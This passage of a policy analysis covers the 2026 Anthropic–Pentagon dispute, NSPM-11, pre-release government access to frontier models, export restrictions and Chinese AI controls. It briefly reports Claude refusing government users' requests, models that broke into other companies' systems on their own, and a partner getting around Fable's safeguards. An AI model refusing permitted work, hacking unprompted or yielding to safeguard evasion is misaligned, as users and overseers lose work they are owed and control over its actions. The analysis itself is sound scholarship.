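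The D.C. Circuit appeals court took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company could "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

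The evidence about refusals is weaker than it first appears. In Lin's court, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it, though no set of tests can cover every situation that might arise in a war. Government lawyers argued before Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials could not evaluate them like physical equipment, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

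That argument applies to every frontier lab, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company openly building safety limits into its product.

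The two courts could reach different conclusions about the designations because the laws are worded differently, but that cannot explain why they also disagreed about the government's reasons for acting. Lin relied heavily on what officials said at the time, including posts in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company".

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It complained that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had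 reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to keep track of them all, and might have to argue with a company during an emergency about what counted as "mass" surveillance.

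Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Anthropic had tested Claude and knew a good deal about how the model failed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A promise of "lawful" use also offers limited protection when the law is out of date. The government would decide first what was lawful, often in secret, so a court might never review its decision.

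Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from another company. The Pentagon's argument about authority is a good reason to do so, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons built by contractors, because a restriction on one component could affect the whole weapon. But it does not justify forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude for payroll. Anthropic's argument is strongest before a sale, when the buyer can still choose another supplier, and weaker once soldiers depend on the model, because replacing it takes time.

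Congress could settle much of the dispute by setting rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those rules would bind the military whichever company supplied the model, and companies would have less reason to write their own.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. In July, OpenAI said its contracts did not allow the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions or directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As stated, these limits cover both of Anthropic's and add a third.

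OpenAI's limits seem to conflict with Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use. The Pentagon may have made an exception, or it may think the limits only forbid what is already illegal. In that case, they would give little protection if the law changed. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly accepted were "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just won work his company had lost.

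If OpenAI's limits are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had called an attempted veto when it came from Anthropic. That would support Lin's conclusion that Anthropic's public criticism mattered more than its terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, which suggests that some had accepted looser terms, but he said this while negotiating, so it may not be reliable.

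### Relations at the end of 2026

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun introducing other frontier models adapted for military use.

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks", in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. It had told Lin that the full set of sanctions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Her orders blocked the broadest sanctions, and investors evidently did not expect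 the rest to ruin the company.

Other agencies have worked with Anthropic much more readily. The National Security Agency, although part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that Amazon's government cloud now offered Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, although Anthropic did not say how serious they were or how many had been fixed. Michael had said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it was good at finding and repairing such flaws. His explanation is reasonable for a tool that protects networks, but it is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own products.

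### NSPM-11

While the lawsuits were pending, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing a Biden memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from careful governance to rapid adoption.

Trump gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that staff could get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the gap between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff, which is further evidence that the state was behind in access to AI. Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source systems where they can, but may develop their own when security or mission needs rule those out. Officials also had 90 days to plan for the secure computing centres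 needed to run the models.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or make major changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic already had no technical way to do this to the copies of Claude Gov running on the Pentagon's systems. The rule matters more when a model runs on a company's own servers. A contract can forbid the company to cut off an agency, but having a copy of the weights protects the agency better. The rule therefore gives agencies a reason to want their own copies, but no legal right to demand them.

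It is less clear whether a contractual limit on use counts as the ability to "prevent use". The Pentagon would probably say it does, but Anthropic could reply that a written condition does not switch anything off.

Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including those on which they are subcontractors. They can end a contract for default, when the company has broken its terms, or for convenience, which requires no breach. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence and other essential work. They must report each exception to two senior White House advisers within 30 days.

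Officials could stop buying from Anthropic even if it won its appeal, because they do not have to show a risk of sabotage to end a contract for convenience. They would still have to respect the First Amendment, but a company might find retaliation harder to prove if officials ended its contract without attacking it in public. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, and its exceptions could let some agencies keep working with the company.

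Trump also directed the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) told clients that this could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls its assurances on civil liberties lip service. Neither provision resolves Anthropic's objection to "all lawful uses", because the administration can loosen its own weapons policy and the ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't cover any surveillance the law allows.

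### Use, continuity and ownership

The Pentagon wanted to decide how it used Claude and to be sure that nobody could cut off its access. It had to bargain for both because it relied on a private company's technology. If it had had an equally good model of its own, it would not have needed six months to stop using Claude, and it would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act.

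There is little evidence that the Pentagon was trying to own Anthropic or its models. Hegseth did not demand shares, a transfer of the company or a permanent right to its weights, and NSPM-11 did not require any of these. The Pentagon came closest to seeking ownership when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a threat it abandoned. But a government that can run its own copy of a model for any lawful purpose has much of what an owner would want from it.

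The designation was not an attempt to gain exclusive access either, since the Pentagon gave up most of its own access to Claude. Hegseth's ban would have stopped military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but the public could still use Claude.

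## Early access to AI models and limits on their release

While the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, other parts of the US government were asking AI companies for earlier access to their models, and sometimes asking them to keep a model from other customers. Officials may have wanted to check dangerous systems before the public got them, or to use new capabilities before anyone else could. Either motive could explain the requests, so what officials did next is better evidence of their motives. If they were worried about safety, they would press companies to fix flaws and treat equally capable models alike, whereas if they wanted a head start, they would care more about who else had a model and for how long.

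### Testing agreements from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier developers.

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, bringing the number of companies to five. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities (Claims Journal, *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). The new terms also allow testing in classified settings (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026). Evaluators can come from the TRAINS task force, whose members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security,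 the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The evaluators look for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*).

The agreements are fairly good evidence that officials wanted safety checks. They began well over a year before any model's hacking ability alarmed officials in Washington, a civilian agency ran them, and the tests covered dangers of little use to a spy agency. But officials who test a model with its safeguards removed also learn what it could do for them, and the NSA belongs to the task force.

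The White House did not treat CAISI as a valued safety programme. In April 2026 it forced out the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher named Collin Burns, after four days. It then told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. That rivalry could explain why officials restricted what the centre published, even if the government had no plan to keep new capabilities for the state.

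### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump's executive order of 2 June put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for sharing models, and gave them 60 days to do it. They had to consult the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, but the order did not give the institute a leading role.

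Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can let the government use it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The company and officials choose these partners together, and the partners are supposed to use their early access to protect critical infrastructure. The text in the Federal Register provides for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats.

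Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing in the order. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed it without a statute. The scheme has no formal penalty for refusing, as was the case with the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s.

Much of the order is about defence. It set up a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The administration would have had little reason to organise repairs if it only wanted to collect secret flaws.

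The NSA's role is harder to interpret because the agency both exploits flaws and fixes them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money.

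The threshold also covers only hacking. A model that could help somebody design a virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order, even though CAISI tests for biological dangers. Hacking is probably the skill the NSA would most like to have first, which could explain the narrow scope. But officials may simply have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had just alarmed them.

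### Models that stay inside the company

The 30-day period ends on the date when a company plans to give a model to its partners. If the company has no such plan, the period never starts, so the government may never see a model that only the company's own staff use.

Labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and CAISI has tested some of these unreleased models. A company might withhold a model because it is unsafe or too expensive to offer widely, or because it is more valuable for the company's own research.

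Whatever their motive, officials ought to be interested in internal models. A foreign spy could steal one, it could do harm on the company's own computers, and it might be the best hacking tool in the country. If the White House had mainly wanted the strongest capability, it would naturally have asked for models at the end of training. Instead it tied access to release, when other people would get the model, which fits a concern about misuse better. But the companies might have refused to share more in a voluntary scheme, and a senior NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models.

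### Wider access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic then planned to add another 70. The White House opposed the expansion on national security grounds and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

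The concern about computing power is some of the clearest evidence that officials wanted the capability for the state. A company's chips can process only so many queries at once, so going from 50 organisations to 120 could have left less capacity for government users, which had reportedly included the NSA since April. Most large customers worried about a supplier's capacity would pay to reserve some, and could not expect the supplier to turn other customers away.

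The security argument is reasonable, since each new organisation would bring more people who might misuse the model or leak what it found. But each organisation would also be able to repair its own software sooner. If officials had mainly wanted to reduce the number of flaws in American networks, one might have expected them to help Anthropic find more chips.

The government never had exclusive access to Mythos, since dozens of organisations were already using it. Its opposition to expanding access stopped the expansion only briefly. Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June, the day Trump signed the executive order, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. The episode therefore shows officials seeking priority over other users for about a month, which is much less than exclusive access.

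### The export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Rozenshtein (2026) compares the two sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the restriction as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the partner had exposed only a few minor weaknesses. It said the government had known about them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's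 GPT-5.5, had them too.

Sacks described the restriction as a safety measure, and parts of the record support him. The department was responding to a particular weakness, did not ask for the model's weights or for more access, and withdrew the restriction after 18 days of talks. After a G7 summit in mid-June, RUSI reported that Anthropic and the White House were working on a way to rate the severity of such weaknesses.

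The restriction applied only to foreigners, which suggests that officials were trying to keep a hacking tool from other countries more than they were worried about safety in general. An American criminal could get around Fable's safeguards as easily as a foreign one. But export law deals with foreigners, so officials may have limited the restriction to them because that was the law they had available.

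CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that CAISI's work had little effect on the decision. The decision depended more on a contest for influence among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

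Some officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it came after the release and was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

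### Whether using a model counts as an export

The US government had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" letter. Such letters let the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Officials had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

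Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the department's letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. The department did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would help. It also cited a law on temporary controls for emerging technologies.

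Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). It is hard to decide what Anthropic exports when a foreigner types in a question.

| What the government might control | Who would be affected | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign staff who work with them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
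| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get help with a cyberattack, for example | Arguably, because an answer could contain technical information that the rules control |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because the user never receives the model |

The letter appeared to restrict any use. That position is hard to defend because regulators said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it, and they have treated cloud computing as a service that export controls don't cover. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

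The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. If a foreign company can copy many of a model's skills this way, giving it access is a bit like giving it the technology. But giving a foreigner in the United States an ordinary finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with great effort, work backwards from the program to its source code.

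A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the restriction a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide whether the theory was sound. Officials may therefore rely on the theory again. The threat alone could be enough to make companies comply, since few would want their newest model offline while a judge considered the case.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

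OpenAI was the next company to face a restriction. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that Cairncross's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

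OpenAI agreed and launched the limited version the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The request makes it less likely that officials restricted Fable only out of spite, because OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did. The delay was also too short to give the state much of an advantage. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before the limited launch, and the public waited only about two weeks longer.

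It is less clear that the delay made the model safer. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities found by the British government's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. Unless the NSA or another American agency found some and kept them secret, the most productive government safety testing of the model seems to have come from Britain.

The request also went beyond the executive order, which allows the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get a model but does not specify how long the public must then wait. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a company should be free to release its model when the review period ends. Officials who wanted more time would have to name the law that allowed it and explain their reasons.

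OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Companies cannot prepare for a safety check if they don't know its standards, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply those standards equally.

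### Who chooses the trusted partners

Until the summer, the companies decided who could use their restricted models. Anthropic offered Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI offered its own hacking model through Daybreak. In July CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partners in both programmes. A White House official denied that the government provided "approvals for AI releases" and said participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

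Government records later undermined the denial. In October officials listed the documents they were withholding from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that had sued for information about the reviews. The list included 28 records, nearly all emails, sent to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September. These records identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The denial may still be literally true, because approving a customer is different from approving a release, but the difference is small for a company whose model is available only to approved customers.

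Screening customers makes sense for a model that can break into computers, because it can let in a bank's security team and keep out a company secretly working for a foreign spy agency. By August about 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Without published criteria, officials could favour political allies or firms with good lobbyists. They could also leave out organisations whose networks the NSA hoped to enter, though there is no public evidence that they did.

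A request about Britain is stronger evidence that officials cared about being first. In September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with allies, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the government to add others. The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost early access altogether.

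If officials had mainly wanted to find dangerous flaws in the models, they would have had good reason to include the British testers, who had a strong record of finding them. But the official's explanation was still about defence. A government can want a capability first so that it can repair its own networks, which may describe the administration's aims better than either motive alone. Getting it first would also leave America's allies exposed for longer to any flaws the model could find.

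Sacks objected to the new controls for another reason. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote. If a foreign model is nearly as good at hacking, restricting American partners' access leaves defenders without the best tools while attackers can use the foreign model.

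### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios story cited in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that companies had still not seen the details of the final version on 4 August, shortly before the White House briefed them.

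The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company had taken part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive".

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the reviews. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Officials withheld the seven-page framework partly on national security grounds, although one of them had told Axios in August that they might not publish it even if it was unclassified.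 The only record they identified as covering the legal basis was a draft of an executive order from May.

Some secrecy is reasonable whatever the motive. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and foreign agencies could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A similar rule for AI could state which hacking abilities trigger a review. The security benefit of hiding how long a review lasted, or whether it took place, is less clear.

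Publishing the framework would still not show why officials wanted early access. The number of software flaws agencies found with models they received early, and the number they reported for repair, would be more useful. An agency that reported nearly all of them would appear to be using its access for defense, while one that kept the most valuable flaws secret would be using the 30 days to gain an advantage.

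### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration also had to deal with models that had broken into other companies' systems on their own. On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to set up internal controls, give a team the power to run them, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. They also said they would try to prevent their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to details from Reuters in the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

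The accord seems to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might be able to punish a company that broke its public promises. The accord does not specify when the government may restrict a model or what powers it may use.

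The commitments concern safety and give the government no new access to models, so they are poor evidence that officials wanted to have the capability first. They also let companies choose their own auditors. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and ruled out federal regulation, which suggests that he wanted safer models but did not want the government to do much of the checking.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The others in charge are Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

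Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed the administration treating model safety as a matter for national security officials acting in secret. That is a fair reading of those two appointments, but the Force also includes a consumer protection regulator, and Clayton has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. Trump did not say what powers the Force would have, and its membership is weak evidence of what it will do until it demands access to a model or restricts one.

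### CAISSI's money and independence

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. It reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

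The White House approved a request for $9 billion, 900 times CAISI's annual budget, to help spy agencies run the newest AI models. The comparison exaggerates the difference in priorities, because chips cost far more than testers and the NSA's own testing budget is secret. Even so, the government could have afforded much more safety testing if that had been its main aim.

Congress has considered spending more. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that the centre could use more resources and said it was hard to recruit experts who could earn much more at private companies.

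The centre has also lost much of its independence. In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it, according to the report that CNA relayed in October. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decision-making. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to the White House. Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of the standards institute was filling in as director.

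Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more money and influence. It had little influence over the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions when it was further from the White House. But testers may find it harder to say that a model is safe or dangerous when they work for the people deciding whether to restrict it. Because the centre no longer publishes its research, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if testers held back.

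## How China, Britain and the European Union claim access to private AI

The US government got early access to new AI models in 2026 mostly by asking, and no law required the companies to agree. China's government can demand much more from its own companies. Britain, like the United States, relies on companies agreeing, while the European Union (EU) has strong legal powers that it uses to regulate its market.

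| | China | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can officials demand? | Test accounts and safety reports for public AI services, and news of software flaws within 48 hours | Nothing, but companies agree to tests | Documents, and access to a model to evaluate it |
| Do they see a model before release? | Yes, if it is for the Chinese public | Often | Not usually |
| Can they stop its release or sale? | Yes | No | Yes, in serious cases |
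| Can they direct its use? | To a large extent | No | No |

### Filing a model with the Chinese regulator

Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that officials were testing the models themselves, although the written rules make filing look like a formality.

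In China, a company first completes an older, fairly easy registration for algorithms. For a public chatbot, it then submits a report on its own safety tests, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials accounts to question the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but the process can go on for a long time.

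Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only register their safety assessments. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. Sheehan's description seems more accurate for public chatbots, since officials can keep them offline.

Chinese officials pay most attention to politics. Portfolio's *Ilyenre sem volt még példa* (2024) reported that they tested models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot with questions about Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects, and also examined the training data. Companies had to update their lists of sensitive keywords every week. Officials would learn little from these tests about whether a model could break into a computer network.

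The number of filings also limits how closely officials can examine each one. The regulator had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By March 2025 it had accepted 346 services, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Companies completed 133 of those filings in September and October, more than two a day. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was already struggling to keep up.

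Officials can see a model's answers through a test account, but they do not get its weights. The duty to file also applies only to services for the Chinese public, so officials could miss a model that a lab uses internally. Newer Chinese rules deal with other dangers. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May 2026 policy that directs developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour.

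### State shares, intelligence duties and travel limits

The Chinese state sometimes gets special rights in a company by buying a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats. DeepSeek also gave the state special rights in June 2026, when it first raised money from outsiders. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays a report that a national AI fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights. The others also had to keep their money in for five years.

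The fund contributed about 1 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. At the reported valuation, that would buy roughly 0.25% of DeepSeek. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of about 84%, so the fund cannot outvote him. State-backed institutions also joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

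China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An agency could cite the law to ask a lab for a private copy of a model, and outsiders would probably never hear of the request. But The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. The armed forces can download open-weight models, so they may not need the labs' help.

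The government's limits on people are much more visible. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. Since 15 September, exit rules have let authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger China's industrial or technological security. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad.

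China also limits foreign investment in its AI companies. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026) reports that strategically important AI companies have needed permission to accept American investment since April. Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. The state came close to treating a private company as its own, but it blocked the sale without seizing the company.

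In October the commerce ministry proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need to meet only one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models had reached this size.
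- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

The draft rules exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rules become final. They would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker hacking abilities, and that Alibaba has withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. The companies may have had reasons other than the draft rules, since hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

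### Why Beijing might avoid taking over a lab

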